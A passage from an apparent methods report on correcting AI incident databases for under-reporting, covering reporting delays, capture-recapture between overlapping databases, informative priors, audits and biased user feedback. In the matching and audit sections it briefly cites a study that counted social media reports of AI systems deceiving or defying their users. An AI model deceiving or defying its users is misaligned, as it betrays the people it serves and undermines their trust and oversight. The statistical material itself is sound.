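A delay correction estimates how many incidents a source will eventually record. This total, called the "total observable count", may still be lower than the true count. If a database used to eventually record 20% of incidents and now records only 10%, the corrected recent count will be half what it should be for a fair comparison with earlier counts.

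Some delay statistics are easy to misread. Abraham and colleagues found that 97.7% of recorded deepfake incidents since 2021 entered the database within four months. This figure doesn't account for incidents that were never recorded. It probably also overstates how quickly incidents are recorded, because an incident from 2025 that surfaces in 2028 wasn't yet in the data. Abraham and colleagues also excluded delays of more than five years.

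Reporting delays can also change over time. Suppose 20% of records used to arrive in the first month, but faster news coverage has raised this to 40%. If a month will eventually have 100 records, 40 now arrive in the first month, and a correction that still assumes 20% will estimate a total of 200. Stoner and Economou's model lets the delay pattern change over time, but the most recent changes are the hardest to estimate because the final counts aren't in yet.

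A simpler precaution is to allow the same reporting time for every year's incidents, for example by counting only those that entered the database within twelve months of occurring. This removes the advantage older years get from late additions, but it doesn't correct for changes in how quickly reports arrive.

### What election polls show about shared errors

Election polling has the same structure, with the advantage that the election result eventually shows the true answer. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) divides a poll's error into several parts, including a lasting bias for each pollster, called a *house effect*, and a bias that all pollsters share in a given election. The house effect corresponds to a database's own bias, and the bias common to all pollsters corresponds to shared drift.

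Comparing polls shows which pollsters lean further towards one party than the others do, but not whether all of them miss the same voters. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) lists the bias terms in one of *The Economist*'s election models, including terms for the pollster, the method of interview and the population sampled. Even with many such terms, a model can't detect an error common to every poll from the polls alone.

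Election results let researchers measure that error afterwards. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level elections with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most published margins of error implied. Polls of the same election shared an error that averaged about 2 points in one direction or the other. The paper suggests that they share this error because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar methods to predict who will vote.

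Even a 2-point error limits how much averaging can help. On these figures, an average of 20 polls would typically be off by about 2.6 points, compared with 0.8 if the polls' errors were independent.

Past errors are an unreliable guide to the next one. According to the *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) from AAPOR, the US association of polling researchers, late polls overstated the Democrats' margin over the Republicans by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. In the midterm elections, they overstated the Democrats' margin by 0.1 points in 2018 and the Republicans' by 0.6 in 2022. Correcting the 2022 polls for the 2020 error would have increased the error from 0.6 points to 5.2. The same correction in 2024 would have reduced the error slightly, from 2.7 points to 1.9 in the other direction.

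AI incident databases have no equivalent of an election result to check them against, and their shared drift could easily be larger than that of polls. A polling error of two points on a vote share of 50% is a relative error of 4%, whereas press interest in AI could plausibly change reporting by tens of per cent in a year. Even if someone measured the full number of incidents once, that would establish the reporting probability only for that year, and it would start drifting again the next.

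## Does the overlap between databases show what all of them missed?

The overlap between two databases only shows how many incidents both missed if the databases record incidents independently of each other. AI incident databases don't, because they rely on much of the same news.

The method is called *capture-recapture*. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. For AI incidents, an entry in one database serves as the mark. Capture-recapture matches individual records, whereas bias terms use only each database's total.

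### The two-list estimate

Suppose database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 appear in both. B therefore holds 20% of A's incidents. If B is just as likely to record incidents that A missed, its 200 records are 20% of all incidents, and the total is 1,000.

In symbols, M is the number of incidents that occurred, and pA and pB are the two reporting probabilities:

```
size of A  = M × pA
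size of B  = M × pB
overlap    = M × pA × pB        (if A and B are independent)

size of A × size of B     M × pA × M × pB
---------------------  =  ---------------  =  M
       overlap              M × pA × pB

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000
```

The two databases together hold 440 different incidents, so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. Allowing for chance, the 90% range for the total is about 850 to 1,170. The sizes of the databases alone would have allowed any total from 300 upwards, so the overlap adds a lot of information if the independence assumption is right.

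### When fame decides what gets recorded

Now suppose that 10,000 incidents occur and 500 of them are prominent. Each database has a 40% chance of recording a prominent incident and a 1% chance of recording an obscure one.

| | Incidents | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 500 | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Obscure | 9,500 | 95 | 95 | about 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 295 | 295 | about 81 |

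The formula gives about 1,075 incidents, roughly a tenth of the true number. B holds 27% of A's incidents but only 3% of all incidents, because most of A's incidents are prominent. The estimate is too low because both databases favour prominent incidents, even though neither copies the other.

When both databases have the same chance of recording any given incident, the size of the error is

```
estimate = M / (1 + c²)
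```

where c is the standard deviation of the reporting probability across incidents, divided by its average. Here c² is about 8.3, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 9.3. Like the methods that use only totals, the formula can't detect incidents that had no chance of entering either database.

Applying the formula separately to prominent and obscure incidents would solve the problem on average, since 200 × 200 / 80 = 500 and 95 × 95 / 0.95 = 9,500. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea and requires independence only among cases with the same measured traits. But the analyst has to measure the right traits, and here the estimate for obscure incidents depends on about one shared record. There is a 39% chance of no shared record, which makes the estimate infinite. With two shared records, the estimate falls to about 4,500.

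When databases specialise, the formula instead overestimates the total. Suppose 1,000 incidents are split equally between two languages, and each of two databases records 40% of the incidents in its own language and 5% of those in the other. Each database then holds 225 incidents, they share 20, and the formula gives a total of about 2,530.

Capture-recapture can also distort a trend more than the raw counts do. If the chance of recording an obscure incident rises from 1% to 2% in the prominence example, each database grows by 32%, from 295 to 390 records. The overlap barely changes, so the estimated total rises by 69%, from 1,075 to about 1,815, even though the number of incidents stays the same.

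### More lists need another assumption

With three lists, we can count the incidents in each of seven combinations, such as "in A only" or "in A and B but not C". We want to estimate the number in the eighth combination, "in none of them".

The usual tool is a *log-linear model*, which builds the logarithm of each count from several terms. There is a term for the size of each list, one for the link between each pair of lists, and one for a link among all three, called the highest-order interaction. Thanks to the pair terms, A and B no longer have to be independent. But seven counts can't determine all the terms, so analysts set the highest-order interaction to zero. This gives

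```
             A only × B only × C only × all three
in none  =  ---------------------------------------
            A and B only × A and C only × B and C only
```

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that this assumes the link between A and B is equally strong among incidents in C and incidents not in C. They measure the link by an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that an incident in B is also in A divided by the odds that an incident outside B is in A. The assumption can't be tested with the data, because it involves incidents that are in none of the lists. With four lists, the assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it becomes hard to judge whether it is plausible.

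Here is what the method gives for the same 10,000 incidents if every extra list also records 40% of the prominent incidents and 1% of the obscure ones:

| Lists | Different incidents recorded | Estimated total | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 509 | 1,075 | 950 to 1,230 |
| 3 | 674 | 1,900 | 1,400 to 2,800 |
| 4 | 810 | 6,000 | 2,400 to 17,700 |
| 5 | 927 | 45,000 | 4,500 to 540,000 |

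The estimates start far below 10,000, and with five lists they are more than four times too high. The range widens because the formula multiplies and divides more small counts as lists are added. Analysts often narrow the range by also setting some of the other interactions to zero, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues warn that the estimate can then be wrong by any amount if those interactions exist.

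Another option is to model prominence directly with a *latent class model*, which sorts incidents into hidden classes, such as prominent and obscure, and assumes that the lists are independent within each class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that the overlaps are guaranteed to determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Two classes therefore need four lists, but there are only three main public databases of AI incidents, and real incidents have more than two degrees of prominence.

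### Why more data doesn't settle it

*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that if some animals are easier to catch than others, reasonable models can predict essentially the same data from populations of very different sizes. This problem remains even with very large samples.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) uses an example with five rounds of trapping to compare two standard curves for how the chance of capture varies between animals. The curves predict almost identical shares of animals caught once, twice and so on up to five times. But if researchers catch 100 different animals, they missed 83 under one curve and 156 under the other.

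Ruling out animals that are nearly impossible to catch doesn't solve the problem. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point in six rounds. Two different curves predict exactly the same data, but one implies 22 missed animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 15.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, responded that the data do identify the population size within several commonly used families of curves. That is true but helps only if the analyst knows which family is right, and the 83 and the 156 come from different families. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, estimate the undetected share without specifying the curve. Their estimates converge to a lower bound, so the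 data can still establish a minimum number that researchers missed.

### What a sensitivity analysis can offer

An analyst who can't justify assuming independence can calculate the total under different amounts of dependence. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues did this for civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. They used four lists that together recorded 4,400 deaths. Three lists came from separate interviews with refugees and one came from exhumation reports.

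The American Bar Association's list held 1,528 deaths and Human Rights Watch's held 685, with 108 in common. The two-list formula, which assumes the lists are independent, gives a total of about 9,690 deaths. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues find independence plausible for this pair, because both organisations interviewed over a similarly wide area and neither set out to find or avoid the other's witnesses. For the other five pairs of lists, the same formula gives between about 5,500 and 7,200. A model of all four lists with the highest-order interaction set to zero gives 16,941. The data can't show which estimate is right, so the choice depends on what is known about how each organisation collected its list.

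Human Rights Watch chose some regions because of reports of violations there, so deaths on its list may have been more likely to appear on the other list too. Allowing for this with an odds ratio of about 1.4 raises the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. An odds ratio of about 2 would raise it to the four-list figure.

For two lists, the calculation is simple:

```
in neither = odds ratio × (A only × B only) / both
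```

With 300 and 200 records and 60 in common, this is 560 times the odds ratio:

| Odds ratio | Incidents in neither database | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 560 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,120 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 3,240 |
| 10 | 5,600 | 6,040 |

It is hard to know how large an odds ratio the analysis should allow for. In the example with prominent and obscure incidents, the true odds ratio is about 17, and an analysis that stopped at 1.4 would put the total at no more than about 1,300. We have no good way to rule out an odds ratio as high as 17 for AI incidents.

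But we can be fairly sure that the odds ratio isn't below 1, because two databases that draw on the same news will tend to record the same incidents. The two-list estimate is then a minimum, apart from chance variation. In the example, this raises the lower bound from the 440 incidents on record to 1,000, provided the overlap is counted correctly.

### Matching records of AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiological paper on the method, but they use the databases only to set a lower bound on harm.

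The merged data from Allmendinger and colleagues come closest to what such an estimate needs. They include 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 that only the OECD monitor recorded. If the monitor also held half of the 2,872, the two-list formula would give a total of about 15,100 incidents. If it held a quarter, the total would be about 27,400. A real estimate would therefore depend heavily on how the researchers matched the records.

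Their software joins records that cite the same article. It also groups similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model then decides which of them describe the same event. If a match is uncertain, the model must keep the records separate, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match removes an incident. This rule suits a catalogue but makes a capture-recapture estimate too high. If the matching misses 15 of the 60 shared incidents in the example, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,333. If it wrongly adds 15 matches, the total falls to 800.

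No time window is obviously correct either. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected social media reports of AI systems deceiving or defying their users, merged some groups of reports up to 60 days apart. It acknowledges that its method could miss duplicates and combine separate incidents.

Duplicates and composite stories can distort the estimate even more. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and composite stories. The AIID had six. If all three OECD cases were among those six, the formula would give 6 × 3 / 3 = 6 incidents. With the 77 uncleaned entries, it would give 6 × 77 / 3 = 154.

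Entries in different databases sometimes have no single correct match. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could file this as one incident or as one for each family. If one database has a single entry and another has fifty, the overlap could reasonably be counted as one or fifty. The paper also describes reports that group several car crashes together without enough detail to tell them apart.

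Differences in scope between the databases, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), cause a similar error. Suppose 60 of A's 300 records are controversies that B would never accept. The formula counts them as incidents that B missed and gives 1,000, when the right calculation is 240 × 200 / 60 = 800. An analyst can avoid this by first removing any record that falls outside either database's definition. This takes work because the databases also structure their data differently, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found for AIAAIC and AIID.

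Missed matches, duplicates and differences in scope mostly make the estimate too high, while shared news sources make it too low. These errors could partly cancel and produce a believable total by accident.

### Which pairs would be closer to independent?

The best pairs of databases would collect incidents in different ways. Only one of the two has to be unbiased. If every incident had the same chance of entering that list, the formula would work however much the other list over-represented famous cases.

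| Pair | What links the two | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AIID and the MIT AI Incident Tracker | The tracker adds labels to AIID's own records | Equals AIID's total, as if nothing were missing |
| Any two of AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor | The same news coverage | Far too low, before matching errors |
| AIID and mandatory US crash reports | Serious crashes are harder to leave out of either | Somewhat too low |
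| Company logs and complaints to a regulator | Severe cases are more likely to appear in both | Too low, but press interest matters less |

Databases may also become less independent. The AI Incident Database is adapting its software so that countries, regulators and companies can share data. Sharing should help make each database more complete, but an incident copied from one database to another doesn't help estimate how many incidents both missed.

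Driverless-car crashes are probably the best place to try the method, since companies must report the crashes the rules cover whether or not a journalist notices them. Suppose AIID held 50 such crashes from 2025 and 45 of them also appeared in the official reports. The official reports would then seem 90% complete, and their 1,021 crashes would imply about 1,130 in total. The true figure could be higher, because a company is less likely to leave out a crash that has already been in the news.

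For most other harms, the more independent sources are confidential. A regulator could compare complaints with company logs, but to match them it would need dates, places or account details, which are the details most likely to be withheld by companies or under privacy rules.

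## What outside information can fix the size of the bias?

An analyst can't work out from counts alone what share of incidents a source misses. Five kinds of outside information can help, but each depends on a condition that the analyst can't confirm from the counts.

| Information | What it supplies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A complete register for part of the field | The reporting probability of the other sources in that part | The register misses almost nothing and uses the same definition, and the other sources behave the same way elsewhere |
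| An audited sample | A measured reporting probability | Auditors pick cases at random, whether or not anyone reported them, and find nearly all the harm in them |
| An informative prior | A plausible range for the reporting probability | The range rests on evidence other than the counts and is wide enough to include the truth |
| A variable that affects reporting but not harm | How reporting differs between times or places | The variable has no link to the true rate |
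| A sudden legal change in reporting | The ratio of reporting after the change to reporting before it | Harm, use and definitions stay the same across the date |

The UN's child mortality model relies mainly on complete registers to set the level of its estimates. An audit can also set the level, with far less data. In the earlier example with a Beta(2, 8) prior, the range for the reporting probability was still 4% to 43% after a century of counts. If auditors then search a random sample of AI use and find 100 incidents, 20 of which are in the source, the range narrows to about 14% to 27%.

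Aviation already has a measured reporting rate for wildlife collisions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of those involving commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, 100 reports mean about 110 collisions.

A variable that affects only reporting is less informative, because it can show how much the reporting rate changed but not what the rate is. If a database's editors go on holiday and its count falls by 40%, the reporting rate probably fell by 40%, because the holiday can't have reduced the number of incidents. But we still don't know whether the database normally records half of all incidents or one in a hundred.

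A legal change can at least put an upper limit on the share of incidents that a source recorded before the change. Suppose a new law makes reporting compulsory and a source jumps from 20 records a month to 80, while the number of incidents stays the same. The share recorded rose fourfold, and since it can't exceed 100%, it was at most 25% before the law.

The June 2025 amendment to the US crash-reporting order is harder to interpret because it made two changes at once while fleets were growing, so the break in the series mixes several effects. An analyst could apply the new damage threshold to the older records, then compare crashes that meet the same threshold before and after the amendment. New York's law has such high thresholds that it will probably produce too few reports to estimate anything.

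### Tuberculosis in Brazil

Brazilian law requires notification of tuberculosis cases, but the national register still misses some. Stoner and colleagues estimated how many, using counts from 557 regions for 2012 to 2014. In outline, their model is

```
true cases      ~ Poisson(population × true rate)
recorded cases  ~ Binomial(true cases, reporting probability)

log(true rate)               = a0 + unemployment + urbanisation + crowding
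                                  + indigenous share + regional effects
logit(reporting probability) = b0 + speed of treatment + random effect
```

Each variable name stands for a line or curve that the model fits to that variable. The regional effects let neighbouring regions have similar rates. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 50% and a logit of 2 means 88%. b0 sets the reporting probability in a region with average treatment speed.

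No region had a complete count, so the data couldn't separate a0 from b0. Stoner and colleagues therefore needed a prior for b0, and they built it from World Health Organization (WHO) estimates of the share of cases that Brazil detected:

| Year | Share detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 91% | 78% to 100% |
| 2013 | 84% | 73% to 99% |
| 2014 | 87% | 75% to 100% |

Stoner and colleagues approximated each of the three estimates with a normal distribution on the logit scale and then averaged them. They assumed that the errors move together, as they would if the WHO's method had the same flaw every year. The average is therefore less certain than if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out. The result was a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.4, which puts the reporting probability at about 88%, with a 95% range of 77% to 94%.

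They then widened the standard deviation to 0.6, which stretches the range to about 70% to 96%. They did this partly because their prior only approximated the WHO's uncertainty, and partly because of a simulation.

The simulation generated 100 counts with a true average reporting probability of 50% and fitted the model repeatedly with different priors for b0. Coverage, the share of true counts that fell inside the model's 95% intervals, stayed high when the prior was wide or its centre was close to the truth, but collapsed when the prior was narrow and its centre was far from the truth. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4, coverage began to drop before the centre was 0.5 away from the truth. In the Brazilian case, an error of 0.5 would mean a true reporting probability of 82% instead of 88%, which is well within the WHO's own intervals.

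A moderately wrong prior caused less error. With a prior centred on about 65%, the posterior moved some way back towards the true 50%. But the simulated reporting followed the model's own logistic curve, and real reporting may not, so the posterior may not correct itself this way on real data.

In another experiment, tightening the prior reduced the error in the estimated true counts, but marking some counts as complete in the model reduced it substantially more. Marking counts as complete is also safer, because it misleads the model only if the register is actually incomplete, whereas a tighter prior does harm if it is wrong.

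For Brazil, the model estimated that potentially tens of thousands of cases a year went unreported. Cases were about two-thirds as likely to be reported in regions where fewer than 10% of patients started treatment within a day as in regions where more than 90% did. The regional comparison relies on the counts and the assumption that treatment speed affects only reporting, while the national total depends mostly on the WHO's figures.

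Correcting the count is also easier in Brazil because most tuberculosis cases reach the register. A reporting probability between 70% and 96% means multiplying the recorded count by between 1.04 and 1.4. If an AI incident database records about 2% of incidents, a prior with the same width on the logit scale runs from about 0.6% to 6%, and the multiplier ranges from 16 to 160. A model of AI incidents would therefore need much better outside information than the tuberculosis model to produce an equally useful estimate.

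### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried a similar correction on chatbots. Users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, but few bother, and dissatisfied users are more likely to. The aim is to estimate what share of all replies is satisfactory, which they call quality. For each topic,

```
thumbs up    = replies × quality × response rate of satisfied users
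thumbs down  = replies × (1 − quality) × response rate of dissatisfied users
```

Suppose 1,000 replies get 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. These two counts can't determine three unknowns: quality (the share of replies that satisfy users), the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users. Quality could be 80%, with 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users responding, or it could be 40%, with 10% of each group responding.

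To test their method, Morandi and Viswanathan used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored every reply. They treated a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true share of satisfactory replies 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated biased feedback. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users responded, and dissatisfied users responded up to ten times as often.

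| Method | Estimated quality | Error in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average of the ratings | 26% | 36 | None given |
| Four Bayesian models with weak priors | 30% to 85% | 22 to 33 | All four miss the truth |
| Bayesian model with priors on the feedback channel | 55% | 8 | 38% to 72% |

The successful model had a prior that about 7% of satisfied users respond and another that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It had no informative prior on quality itself. In 50 repetitions with new random biases, its 95% interval contained the true value every time, although its central estimate was too low in 45 of them. A model that assumed equal response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users gave much narrower intervals, which missed the true value all 50 times.

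They also varied the strength of the bias:

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Error of raw average | Error with channel priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no such bias) | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 13 points |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the raw average as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results range from 2.5 to 43. The difference matters because in the first row of those results, the correction makes the estimate worse. Under the prior, dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, so the model corrects for a bias that isn't present in that case.

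The simulation shows that channel priors can work when the model describes the bias correctly, but it is weaker evidence that they work on real feedback. The simulated users always rated honestly, and their decision to respond depended only on the topic and on whether they were satisfied, which is what the model assumes. The prior for satisfied users was centred on 7%, the middle of the simulator's range of 2% to 12%. Morandi and Viswanathan also dropped the 49% of replies that didn't fit any topic, and real replies of that sort may not be as good as the rest.

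For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the company's own dashboard. An operator who sees thumbs up on 5% of replies and thumbs down on 10% would assume that quality is about 50%. That implies that satisfied users respond 10% of the time and dissatisfied users respond twice as often. But putting that rate and ratio back into the equations gives a quality of 50%, whatever the true quality is. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the priors are wide enough to absorb the error.

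Their own motivating example suggests otherwise. Only 34% of that product's ratings were positive, while the corrected quality was 83%. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users must have responded about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. The dashboard method would centre the prior on a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 6.3, which excludes 9.5.

They also recommend checking the result against a small set of hand-labelled replies. If the set is a random sample, it can replace the model. With 400 labelled replies, the interval for the quality estimate would be about 8 points wide, compared with 34 points for the best model.

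### Can repeat reports replace outside information?

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to measure reporting without any outside record. They studied problems such as fallen trees, which residents report to the city. Several people often report the same tree. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the speed of later reports shows how readily people report it:

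```
reporting rate = reports after the first ÷ time from first report to inspection
```

Suppose 1,000 fallen trees each lie in the street for 10 days after the first report and attract 2,000 further reports in total. That is 0.2 reports per tree per day, so a typical tree lies there about 5 days before anyone reports it. The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, and that trees in the same category are equally likely to attract reports.

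The AIID also has repeat reports, but they don't meet the conditions, because news outlets copy each other and favour famous incidents. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues, or about 3.4 reports per incident beyond the first. If those reports met the conditions, only about 3% of incidents would get no report over a similar period, and the database would be about 97% complete, which is not believable.

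### What could serve as a reference for AI incidents?

The US crash register is the most obvious candidate, but it needs a lot of cleaning. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, happened with a human driving, or weren't crashes, and two more had unusable descriptions, which left 736. Treating the original records as a complete count would make a model's reference series 2.3 times too high.

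Teoh and colleagues wanted to compare these crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have done so. A judgement stood if two of the three agreed, and they discussed the rest. They found that only 22% of the 736 crashes might have been reported. Counting only those crashes makes the two sets roughly comparable, so there is no need to estimate how many crashes either set misses.

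The researchers call their method unsustainable as fleets grow, but reading a random sample would be enough for many purposes. A sample of 300 descriptions would be enough to estimate a share of 22% to within about 4 points. Reading descriptions can't reveal crashes that a company never reported, though. To find those, auditors would need vehicle logs or some other record that the company doesn't select. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the insurers' institute that ran the study, notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a rate for the other companies.

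For chatbots, the provider's own logs are the fullest record. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that nobody can determine how far its count of deceptive AI behaviour falls below the true rate without developers' internal monitoring data. Srivastava and Sah say that partnering with the organisations that deploy AI is the most direct way to get the missing denominators.

To estimate the size of the bias, auditors would have to draw their own random sample of conversations and judge them by fixed rules. A provider's published count of violations isn't enough, because it covers only what the provider's systems detected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that companies' detection and reporting criteria may change over time.

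Harmful replies are rare, so a simple random sample would be wasteful. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations and an automatic filter flags 1 million of them. Auditors read 2,000 flagged conversations and find 100 harmful ones, which implies about 50,000 among all those flagged. They also read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones, but the 99 million unflagged conversations could still include up to about 30,000, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from them.

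The auditors could then check how many of their 100 harmful conversations appear in the AIID. Almost certainly none would, which would show only that the reporting probability is below about 3%. But the audit has already estimated the number of harmful conversations, so the analyst no longer needs the database to estimate the level. Measuring the reporting probability is more useful where the database records a sizeable share of incidents. Two yearly audits of 200 incidents each could also measure drift in the reporting probability there. If the share recorded rose from 20% to 30%, the reporting probability would have grown by an estimated factor of 1.5, with a 90% range of about 1.1 to 2.0.

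Surveys can reach people who never told anyone about the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that none included a child's own account. Every record came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Surveying a random sample of families could fill part of that gap.

Surveys are imprecise for rare harms, however. The crime survey behind Bradshaw and Blei's campus model estimated 1.2 sexual assaults per 1,000 people aged 18 to 20 in 2014 and 10.1 in 2018. The 2014 estimate came with a warning that it was based on very few cases or had a very large sampling error. A prior built from a single year of that survey could have been several times too high or too low.

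Surveys also miss AI use that respondents didn't notice. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints of internet crime that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. These are 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. In investment scams, victims linked $632 million of losses to AI, out of more than $8 billion. The FBI thinks this gap suggests that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of the scams didn't use AI.

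An audit of complaints could settle this. Investigators would draw 1,000 complaints at random from those that don't mention AI and examine the surviving messages, recordings and videos. If 50 of them involved AI, that would imply about 49,000 AI-related complaints among all those that year that don't mention it. Victims' own accounts would then identify only about 31% of AI-related complaints, with a 90% range of 27% to 37%. The audit would miss victims who never complained, so estimating the total would still require a survey. It would also miss AI use that left no trace in the evidence.

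### Does bias learned from cars apply to fraud or chatbots?

Audits are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a database's bias for driverless cars, where a good record exists, and let partial pooling carry the result over to other harms. This assumes that a database that misses few crashes also misses few scams. But incidents in different domains come to light in different ways:

| Domain | How an incident usually becomes known | What keeps it hidden |
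|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | The law requires the company to report the crash | Little, if the damage is above the threshold |
| AI-assisted fraud | The victim complains and mentions AI | Shame, or no sign that AI played a part |
| Chatbots | A journalist or a lawsuit tells the story | Harms such as dependency build up without a single event to report |
| AI agents | A researcher or vendor publishes an account | Many companies have no disclosure programme |

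*The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single independent research site, so its count depends heavily on who publishes. If that site closed, the registry's count would drop, whereas a count of crashes would not change.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour incidents that are sudden, dramatic, new, obviously due to AI and in a regulated sector, and whose victims have the means to complain. A robotaxi crash can have all of these traits, so databases would be more likely to include it than a slow harm in an unregulated field, which has almost none.

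Existing figures allow a rough test. The AIID's 1,200 incidents in October 2025 covered every kind of AI harm over many years. Even if all of them were American frauds from 2025, they would equal only about 5% of the AI-related complaints the FBI received that year. Suppose the AIID held 100 fraud cases for 2025, and the pooled model estimated from crash data that the AIID records half of all incidents. The model would then estimate 200 fraud cases, less than 1% of the number of complaints. The comparison is loose because one AIID entry can cover many victims and the FBI doesn't verify every complaint. The earlier figures for harmful chatbot conversations implied a reporting probability of about one in a million.

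Bias also varies within a domain, though by less. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of all US crashes in 2019 weren't reported to the police, compared with about a third of crashes with injuries. Waymo (2025) removed comparisons based on police reports from its safety website, and notes that California's police data systematically omit crashes that damage only property, which makes it harder to compare cities. Liu and colleagues found that New Yorkers in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems with street trees about three times as fast as those in Queens.

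A multilevel model can account for such differences if it has enough domains to learn from. Suppose audits found reporting probabilities of 80%, 2% and 0.01% in three domains. A standard calculation on the log scale would then give a 90% range for the reporting probability in a fourth domain of a few in a billion to 100%, so we would learn practically nothing about it from the three audits. With only the car data, the model couldn't estimate the spread between domains, so the modeller's prior would determine it. A prior that assumed the domains were similar would give a narrow and probably wrong answer for fraud.

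Pooling is more defensible between close relatives, such as robotaxis and driverless delivery vans, or two types of fraud that both use cloned voices. It may also work for one stage of reporting at a time:

```
reporting probability = share that reaches the news × share of those that the database records
```

The share of incidents that reach the news surely differs enormously between crashes and scams. The share of incidents in the news that a database records may be fairly similar across domains, because the same editors decide whether to add a story once it is in an English-language newspaper. Suppose audits in several domains found that this second share is about 40%. For fraud, the analyst would then only need to measure how often a case reaches the news. If one in 500 does, the reporting probability is about 0.08%. The editors might still prefer unusual stories to routine ones, so the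 analyst should also test whether the second share carries over between domains, by leaving out one audited domain, predicting its share from the others, and comparing the prediction with the audit.

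## What do existing models of AI incident data correct for?

Published models of AI incident data correct for factors such as miscategorized records, surges in media attention, late reports and growth in AI use, but none appears to give each source its own bias term. The papers still describe some of the results as true rates or as risk, so it helps to know how each correction changes the numbers.

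### Records in the wrong category

The most detailed Bayesian model comes from software security. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on large language models, based mainly on a vote by practitioners. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson, who lead the ranking project, checked the vote against public records.

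Of the 6,639 labelled records, 342 came from AIAAIC and the other 6,297 from three catalogues of software flaws (CVE, GHSA and OSV). A published flaw may not have harmed anyone, so many of those 6,297 records may not be AI incidents in the sense used here.

Language models sorted the records into 20 categories of risk. They made mistakes, so Lambros and Wilson's model adjusts each category's count using two measures. *Precision* is the share of records filed under a category that belong there. *Recall* is the share of records belonging to a category that the classifier files there. In outline,

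```
corrected count = filed × precision / recall

                = filed × (correct / filed) / (correct / belonging)

                = belonging
```

Low precision lowers the estimate and low recall raises it. Here are three invented categories with 100 filed records each:

| Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 26 |
| 80% | 80% | 100 |
| 90% | 45% | 200 |

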